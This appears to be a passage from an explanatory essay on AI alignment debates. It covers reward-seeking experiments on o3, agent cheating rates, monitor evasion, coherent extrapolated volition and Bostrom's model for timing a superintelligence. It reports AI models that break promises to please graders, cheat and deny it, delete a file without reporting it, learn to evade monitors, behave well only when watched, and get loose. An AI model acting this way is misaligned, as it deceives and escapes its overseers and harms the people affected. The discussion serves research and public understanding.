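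That supports Yudkowsky's claim that developers don't know what they are putting into their systems, but it also gave the developers a practical remedy. All three results probably depend on the models having learned from human writing what good and bad characters are like. A superintelligence might get most of its ability from practice at tasks, as newer models increasingly do, and its behavior might then depend much less on those characters.

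### Whose approval the model follows

The prediction that a model will sometimes choose the score over its developers' wishes got its most direct test in July 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, worked at Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, and at OpenAI. They studied what they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants. A model that does this looks exactly like a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards the right things. So they changed what the model believed:

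1. They had an AI write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world where the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was OpenAI's leadership, users or, as a control, EU law.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

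The preferences had to conflict, because if the documents had said only that graders like a certain style of code, a well-meaning model might have assumed that users liked it too. The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

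| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version also followed the grader's preferences on pure style, such as single or double quotation marks, more than the early version did. Højmark and colleagues separately tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training it to cheat, and found that the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

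These results support Yudkowsky's view, because the late model's written reasoning often described choosing what the grader wanted. The results also count against the hopeful reading of shard theory, since something like the thumbs-up button became more important during training. Turner could fairly answer that the o3 versions had none of the training that companies use to make a model behave, and that the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

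*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt from December, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may differ from o3's in amount or kind, so perhaps only some training runs produce reward-seeking.

One theory is that training on a wide variety of tasks favours reward-seeking. Suppose a model practises a thousand times. With ten kinds of task, it gets a hundred chances to learn the skill each kind needs. With a thousand kinds, it gets only one chance at each, but working out what the grader wants helps every time, so training keeps strengthening that habit. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

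Teun van der Weij and colleagues turned such reasoning into a general framework on 3 December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because they usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on a wider range of cases. But the framework might also show them which pressure to remove, which no one could do for evolution.

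Developers may be able to manage a model that seeks reward while they control the rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing ensures it will behave well when no grader is present. If it was pleasing graders only to protect some other aim, it has no reason to continue once they can't affect it. Graders couldn't affect a superintelligence, and nobody can test a model under those conditions in advance.

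### How often agents cheat

Cheating is easier to count than motives, but a model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but does the job honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Cheating also doesn't require a motive to please a grader, since a simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is cheating even though it has no concept of a grader.

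On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages results from 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

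| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low cheating rates support Barnett's position. Companies can evidently train very capable agents that rarely cheat on tasks like these, and the model in the table that cheated least was also one of the most capable in the world. The differences between models are less reassuring, because Yudkowsky expects the least careful developer to decide the outcome.

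Other tests have gone much worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The tasks and most of the models were probably different, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a single figure for a model's honesty would mean very little. And since a reward-seeker avoids cheating when it expects to get caught, the 0.8% figure could reflect either good values or an ability to tell when it is being watched.

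Models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehaviour in an Anthropic study of August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Using a monitor to catch and punish cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Yudkowsky warned about tools for detecting bad thoughts.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Turner co-authored, tests a different approach. When a monitor catches the model cheating, the model still learns from the episode, but only in a separate set of connections, which the researchers delete after training. This removed both detected and undetected cheating, and the model still learned the task. The method illustrates Pope and Belrose's point well, since nobody can confine what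 a child learns about lying to one part of the brain and then remove it. However, Hu and colleagues used only small models and simple monitors, and the monitor must catch enough cheating for the undetected cheating to be learned in the same separate connections. A superintelligence might cheat in ways so unlike anything the monitor recognises that they would be learned elsewhere in the model.

### Looking inside

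If people could read an AI's goals, they wouldn't need to infer them from its behaviour. Christiano has called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" about research on how to do this, though he agrees that it is hard and that many people are too optimistic.

Some recent results are encouraging. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputes researchers' long-held belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the networks very hard to read. In one open model, Cammarata found that about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). If that is true of other networks, understanding a whole one may be much more feasible than people thought. Africa calls the most optimistic version highly speculative, and researchers who knew what each neuron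 does would still be far from understanding how billions of connections work together.

Researchers can also detect some things that a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, changing the internal signals that represented the grader changed the model's behavior. These findings support Yudkowsky's case, but the tools behind them support Pope and Belrose's, because they let developers check for reward-seeking and not just for cheating.

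Interpretability tools can now reveal some of what happens inside a model, but detecting that it is thinking about its grader is far short of reading its goals. The tools might also fail on a superintelligence, which could use concepts that no human has.

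## Which values should guide a superintelligence

Even if developers could give an AI any goals they liked, they would still have to choose them. People who disagree about religion, politics and the treatment of animals would presumably disagree about these goals too. Yudkowsky thinks even kind and careful people would choose badly if they wrote the goals down themselves, because human values have many parts and losing just one could ruin the future.

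### What happens if one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether it had really done so, and so produce only the feelings. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy the discoveries. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third kind of mind is possible.

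Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to value novelty for its own sake just because it is intelligent. He argues that any capable agent explores for a while to find better options, but that most possible agents would repeat the best thing they had found once further searching stopped helping. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would least like to lose, and says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three.

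Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, so he isn't asking for a future that looks human. He responds to people who would let the future develop on its own by arguing that wanting a rich and surprising galaxy is itself a human value that a paperclip maximiser lacks.

The damage from leaving out one value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter and each can score from 0 to 1. If the worth of a future is the sum of the scores, an AI that left one at 0 and raised the other nine to 1 would still achieve 90% of what was possible. If it is the product, that future would be worth nothing. Consciousness seems to multiply the worth of other things, since adventures are worth little if nobody experiences them, but many smaller pleasures probably add to the total. Yudkowsky says that losing any one of several values would be fatal,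 but he doesn't say this of every value.

The argument also depends on how hard the AI pursues its goal. Two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones when an agent can rearrange galaxies. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a track through several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. He also reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that programs trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, even though faces could be called fragile too, since one without a nose looks wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI trained on human examples would miss boredom altogether. It is weaker evidence against small errors, which might not show until the AI had gone far beyond its examples.

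In a 2010 essay for the IEET, Goertzel agreed that human value is complex but also called it "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". He wrote that people mostly understand it through practice and empathy, so an AGI would learn it best by interacting with them. Past changes persuade him that values are robust, but those changes happened while millions of people with different values restrained one another, and nobody could pursue one version of those values without limit. Both writers could be right, Goertzel about values under those conditions and Yudkowsky about an AI with a fixed goal and no rivals.

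### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence's programmers shouldn't pick its values. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and the programmers give the AI ten commandments, it will ignore everything the commandments leave out. The programmers may also be wrong about morality. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to arrange as many glorious deaths in battle as possible. The Greeks would have done better to ask the superintelligence what they would want if they understood more.

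Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to ask that question for everyone. "Volition" here means what somebody really wants, as opposed to what they choose by mistake. The AI would work it out roughly as follows:

1. Start with everyone alive, and model each mind in as much detail as the question needs.
2. Add knowledge. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B.
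3. Add thinking time. Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes, but after another week he would see a simpler way and prefer it.
4. Make people more like the people they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. The AI doesn't count the plan as part of his volition.
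5. Let people grow up together. The AI models how they would influence each other over time, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
6. Find out where the resulting wishes agree, and act on those.
7. Let the result change the method. If people would want a different procedure, or no such AI at all, the AI replaces itself or shuts down.

The AI would also track how reliable each extrapolated wish is. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

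In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence depends on how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't push cheesecake on anyone, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

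The AI would not intervene where people's considered wishes diverge. It would stop something from turning everyone into paperclips, but it wouldn't choose their pizza toppings. If it found no agreement on anything, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had defined "volition" badly and let them try again. He suggested a limit of about three attempts, because programmers who tried sixteen definitions would really be choosing the answer they liked.

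### An example with two groups

Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing wishes. For illustration, suppose the AI multiplies the number of people who share a wish by its strength, from 0 to 10, and its clarity, from 0 to 1. The AI is deciding whether to fill other planets with wild animals. After extrapolation, 60 of every 100 people like the idea, 10 hate it because prey animals would suffer, and 30 don't care.

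| What the supporters are like | Weight in favour | Weight against |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly keen, and torn about the suffering | 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 |
| Keener, and untroubled by the suffering | 60 × 4 × 1 = 240 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 |

If the supporters are torn, the AI doesn't create the wild planets, and it might stop other people from creating them. It could also look for something both groups would accept, such as planets whose animals can't suffer. But if the supporters are untroubled, they win even if the AI gives opposition double weight. The minority then has to watch what it regards as an atrocity, even though the AI fully considered its views.

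### Whose wishes count, and who checks the answer

Yudkowsky accepted that CEV could give terrible results if enough people turned out to be selfish at heart. In his example, 80% of humanity might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because, he said, if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

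Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) describes a possible safeguard called a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The decision would be difficult because a good future might horrify us. An American in 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 on hearing of interracial marriage. But if nobody checks the predicted outcome, a programming error could destroy the world.

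Arbital suggests a more elaborate check. The AI would work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, and use the result to accept or reject everyone's CEV. After a rejection, it would try again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore others' welfare if it had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. This could prevent the torture, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, and Yudkowsky designed CEV largely to avoid such privileges.

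Yudkowsky's proposal gives no vote to animals, the dead or people not yet born. The AI would take them into account only if living people would want it to after reflection, so animals are protected only as far as humans care about them. He limits the vote to living people partly for political reasons. Everyone alive is an obvious group to agree on, he argues, and animals can't withdraw their support from the project. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the choice is so obvious. Rich people might want votes in proportion to their present influence, while traditionalists might include everyone who ever lived. Equal votes would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem unlikely to discourage those people from fighting over AI.

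Goertzel objected in 2010 that CEV is "incredibly infeasible". To predict what someone would think after fifty more years of growing up, an AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation was itself a person. Yudkowsky hoped that rough predictions about whole populations would be enough, but he worried that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results.

### Goertzel's alternative

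Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, proposed working from the values people already have. Each person has a set of goals and beliefs, often inconsistent. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI would search for a single set that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people hold, and support from evidence. Somebody would have to decide how to measure and weight these criteria. Goertzel sees that flexibility as an advantage, though it also gives whoever makes those choices a good deal of influence over the answer.

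He also avoided extrapolation because, according to the AI Alignment Forum's summary, he thinks resolving our own inconsistencies is an essential part of being human, and CEV would do it for us. He accepted that his method would keep more of humanity's bad qualities than CEV would.

People took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", so in 2012 he renamed the idea. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains that he wanted a "conceptual blend" of different outlooks. If one friend wants a holiday in the mountains and another wants the beach, the average might be a dull town halfway between, while a blend would be a coast with mountains behind it.

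Goertzel's method would be much easier for the AI to carry out, because people's present values are easier to learn than their hypothetical ones. But in a society that accepted slavery, it would probably have produced a more coherent defence of slavery. Testing values against evidence would remove any support for slavery that rested on false beliefs about the slaves, but not the support that came from self-interest.

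### Where Yudkowsky stands now

The central lesson of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that programmers mustn't give an AI a list of things they think are good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky called this lesson "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI. He still likes CEV but no longer thinks people like us should try to carry it out. Arbital describes CEV as a target for a second AI at the earliest, after a simpler one has removed the immediate danger.

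In a note added to that page in 2023, Yudkowsky described a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of settling conflicts between extrapolated wishes. Under this method, if people fail to agree, the AI puts a randomly chosen person in charge of everything. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Without an agreement, the expected value for the other 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% every galaxy in return for a promise not to create Hell. Yudkowsky agreed that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. He added that implementing it probably wasn't a good move for unenhanced humans, even if they had a long time to think.

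In *Aligned to whom?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still call coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "our own stab" at the question and would still include all living humans. But they consider the question a distraction from stopping superintelligence, because a government that thinks it could choose a superintelligence's values has a reason to race to build one. They say such a government would be reaching for "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". This fits their belief that nobody can make an AI pursue the values they choose. Anyone who thinks current training partly works needs an answer sooner, because developers are already choosing values for their systems.

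### Whether anyone knows how to do philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, doubts that people know enough to delegate these questions. CEV assumes that people who thought for longer would reach better answers. Longer thought helps in mathematics, where people can check proofs, and in physics, where they can run experiments. Philosophy has no such checks, and Dai thinks human opinions tend to diverge without them, as they have in religion and politics. Somebody would need to understand what philosophical progress is and how to recognise it before they could programme an AI to philosophise well. Dai calls this subject metaphilosophy and says we know almost nothing about it. He would expect implementing something like CEV to take many decades of work even after someone found a promising approach.

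Paul Christiano replied that an AI could leave the philosophy to people. In his scenario, the AI keeps a group of people safe for a hundred years while it gathers resources, then gives them control. They could settle some questions and put off the rest for another century. The AI would have to understand what it means for people to be secure and in control, but not what justice or consciousness is. Christiano disliked several things about this scenario, including that only the people in the group survive, but he used it to show how little philosophy an AI might need.

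Dai answered that the group might use its enormous power before it knew how to do so safely. The AI might also face philosophical questions that couldn't wait. Suppose two equally powerful AIs consider merging, and one suggests tossing a coin for control of everything. The toss is as good as an even split for owners who value every galaxy equally, but far worse for owners who would be nearly as happy with half the galaxies as with all of them. An AI with a poor theory of bargaining could accept the toss anyway and lose its owners' entire future in a moment.

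Christiano thinks simple rules would handle most such deals well enough. In his scenario, an AI needs much less philosophy, as long as no rival forces it to hurry. Dai's worry is much harder to dismiss if several superintelligences are competing.

### The wish to control the whole future

The claim that value is fragile applies to people as well as machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that some of his friends would happily accept one perfect experience repeated for ever, or a life of imaginary achievements inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they are almost paperclip maximisers. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure could also see each other as almost paperclip maximisers if they defined perfect pleasure slightly differently. More knowledge might lead them all to the same values, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has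 defended.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust only themselves with the future, and not even themselves for long, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and says Yudkowsky doesn't hold it either. Carlsmith thinks many people would make something far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe. But he points out that human societies have never relied on everyone having the right values. They use checks and balances to keep anyone from having unlimited power.

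He therefore thinks alignment is partly a problem about power. Any agent, human or machine, that could remake every galaxy to suit itself would be frightening. Dividing the universe among many AIs isn't enough, because if one wanted staples and another thumbtacks, they might leave no room for people. He concludes that good values need enough power behind them to protect them, but not control over everything.

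A reader of the essay objected to any suggestion that we are worse off whenever powerful beings with different values join the world. The reader argued that population growth adds such beings all the time, and that hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with a tenth as many people. This objection works for newcomers who trade with us and obey the same laws, but not for those strong enough to take what they want.

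Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's advice, because a single system would decide how much to leave to people. This would be true even if, as Yudkowsky guessed, the system gave humanity emergency help and a few background rules, then left people to run their own lives.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

Yudkowsky values a universe of paperclips at roughly nothing. People who prioritize preventing suffering think far worse outcomes are possible, since paperclips can't feel pain. Some are negative utilitarians, who think only reducing suffering matters. Others also value happiness but think no amount of it can make up for someone else's torture. They often argue that a person in agony needs help urgently, whereas someone who never exists isn't missing out on happiness.

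Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the ethics of suffering, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would probably increase suffering even if human values guided it. People might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations full of conscious creatures. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor's 2017 paper *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* defines a "suffering risk", or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. It argues that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A superintelligence could prevent this suffering, but it could also cause it without any cruelty, for instance by running huge numbers of programs that happen to feel pain.

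These views can reverse the usual priorities. Tomasik worries especially about an AI whose values are almost right. An AI that only maximizes paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with minds, while one with a flawed version of human values might create trillions of conscious beings and treat them horribly. The invented figures below illustrate how this affects the case for alignment research.

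| Outcome | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and no suffering | 90% | 65% |
| A good future | 10% | 30% |
| Almost the right values, and vast suffering | 0% | 5% |

Yudkowsky would want research that tripled the chance of a good future. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might oppose it if it also created a 5% chance of the worst outcome. But if careless developers would otherwise have a 10% chance of causing vast suffering, both would support research that halved that risk. Sotala and Gloor think some ordinary safety work reduces suffering risks, and that other safeguards could target them specifically. For example, developers might design an AI that, if its values went wrong, would shut down or pursue something that involved no minds.

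The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would favour painlessly killing everyone, which nearly all people find monstrous. Carlsmith uses it to show how much similar people can disagree about what the future should be. Classical and negative utilitarians read the same blogs and reason in much the same way, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it of life. People can avoid the objection by giving suffering extra weight while still valuing other things, and Sotala and Gloor say that many value systems have reason to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

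David Pearce is a negative utilitarian who wants humanity to survive. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, including wild animals, and to replace it with differing degrees of happiness. If humans died out, predators and parasites would go on hurting animals, and no other species on Earth could stop it.

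## Whether delay saves lives or costs them

People who agreed on a superintelligence's values would still have to decide when to build it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases it might have cured. Those deaths are central to Max More's case for AGI. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for patience in his early work. In 2026 he calculated how long people should wait if only those alive today counted, and often found that they should wait a few years or less.

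### Two ways of counting

Suppose everyone alive has a long, happy life, but nobody has children and humanity dies out. This is an enormous loss on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, but not on a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome only by its effects on people who already exist.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that every century of delay in settling space prevents a vast number of possible happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the time available, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He ended *Superintelligence* (2014) by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

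A person-affecting view gives a very different answer, because nobody alive today would benefit from a superintelligence that arrived in ten million years, or even in two hundred. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day.

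### Launching now or never

His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that without one, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country today. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

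Let *x* be the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or one third.

By this way of counting, even a modest gain in lifespan could justify a large risk. But when the risk is very high, a small difference in it can reverse the conclusion. At a 95% risk, launching gives people 70 years on average, more than the 40 they would otherwise expect. At a 99% risk, it gives them 14. Scott Alexander guessed that MIRI's estimate of the risk lies between those two percentages, and nobody knows how to measure the risk that precisely.

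Risk here means the risk of extinction. It may be lower than the risk of losing control because, as Bostrom notes, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, since people could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's second model assumes that the risk falls exponentially. Call the rate of fall *k*, the yearly death rate before superintelligence *m*₀, and the yearly death rate after a successful launch *m*₁. If the risk at some moment is *p*, waiting roughly one more year has three effects:

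1. The risk falls by *k* × *p*.
2. A person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year. This costs them the long life only if the launch would have worked, so the loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).
3. A person who waits gets to live that year anyway. A year is 1/1,400 of the long life, which is *m*₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first and third effects together outweigh the second. They balance when *k* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

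*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *k* = 0.1 and a risk of 50% today, waiting one year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. Ordinary deaths during that year lower a person's chance of reaching the long life by about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The gain and loss from waiting longer balance after about 9.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. By then 21% of today's people would have died in the model, but the launch is so much safer that a person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%.

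The formula in Bostrom's appendix is the same condition, rearranged to give the waiting time. He gets 9.4 years for this case. His figure differs slightly because he has the risk fall by 10% each year, which makes *k* a little more than 0.1.

The table gives his waiting times for other cases. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years by mistake, and his formula gives 31.)

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
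|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The optimal waits in the model are short when safety research goes very quickly, because the work is soon done, but they can also be short when it goes very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, despite even odds of killing everyone.

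Under this model, someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's risk estimates could still support a halt lasting decades, even if they cared only about people alive now. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait about 35 years before launching. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years, and if it never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

The model also overstates the current death rate. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people are fairly young and will die later than the model implies, so fewer would die during a short delay. The relevant rate is the one at launch, when today's people will be older. If it is 1% a year by then, the threshold in the worked example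 falls from 19% to about 8%, and the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 18.

### What makes a year of life worth more or less

Bostrom then changes what the model counts, one step at a time. These are the results for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

| What the model counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Years of life, all equally | 9.4 years |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years |
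| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years favours waiting because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years counts for only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times as much. Discounting affects the choice between now and never much more than it affects how long to wait. It lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, so the paper's most quoted number depends heavily on people valuing the year 3000 as much as next year.

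If life would be better after superintelligence, that is a reason to hurry. If it would be good enough, discounting the future is another reason, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement. The last change in the table reflects ordinary caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though the average number of years is the same as if they didn't toss it.

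Giving priority to the worst off usually means launching sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. Bostrom finds that the younger populations of poor countries don't reverse this. Young people can wait longer, but their numbers only narrow the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries.

Bostrom accepts that the wait would be significantly longer if about seventy years counts as a full life, because the young would then stand to lose most. But he thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds were willing to give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health.

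A bigger problem is that everyone in the model gets the long life. The poor would face the same risk of extinction as the rich, but they might not get the treatment. If someone has only a one in ten chance of getting it and would otherwise live a normal lifespan, their highest acceptable risk in the simple calculation falls from 97% to 77%. That is still very high, but the poor could benefit from a longer wait if it gave governments time to guarantee access.

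### Why he favours a late pause

Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most just after developers have built an AGI and before they deploy it widely. Before the AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how it will work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects safety research to progress very fast for a few months and fairly fast for about a year, then slow down as the easier problems run out.

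One of his scenarios has AGI arriving in five years. The risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, so it is still 39% when AGI arrives. It then falls at 70% a year for three or four months, and at 25% a year for another year. The best pause is about sixteen months, which roughly halves the risk, to 20%.

If people could also speed up the first stage, their best choice under the model would be to build AGI at once instead of in five years, then pause for the same sixteen months. They would launch five years sooner, at a slightly higher risk of about 26%. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

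Bostrom's conclusion follows from rates of progress that he assumed and didn't measure. His plan also requires people to keep a finished AGI under control while they study it. He allows that near-AGI may make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and this shortens the best pause. But he assumes that an AI can't take over from inside the laboratory. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) announced his paper in February, and the agents that got loose at OpenAI that May are a good reason to doubt this assumption.

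In another version of the model, people use test results to decide when to launch. A system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 95% of its tests, so people usually find out that it is very dangerous, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They would be even less useful if a dangerous AI could recognise a test and behave well, as Yudkowsky expects.

Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, because he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than most of the pauses his model recommends. He also suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

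Bostrom is warier of a worldwide ban such as MIRI's treaty. He says it could push development into secret programmes, or require a system of control that turns totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might improve during the ban, so that AI advances explosively afterwards. The ban might never end, because the people in charge will rarely be very old or very ill, and each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to put off the launch. Many of these dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. The paper therefore can't establish that a badly run pause would be worse than no pause, and he says it doesn't support any particular policy.

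### People the model leaves out

Most critics first objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong comments, one reader compared the person-affecting view to that of somebody who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. The reader added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

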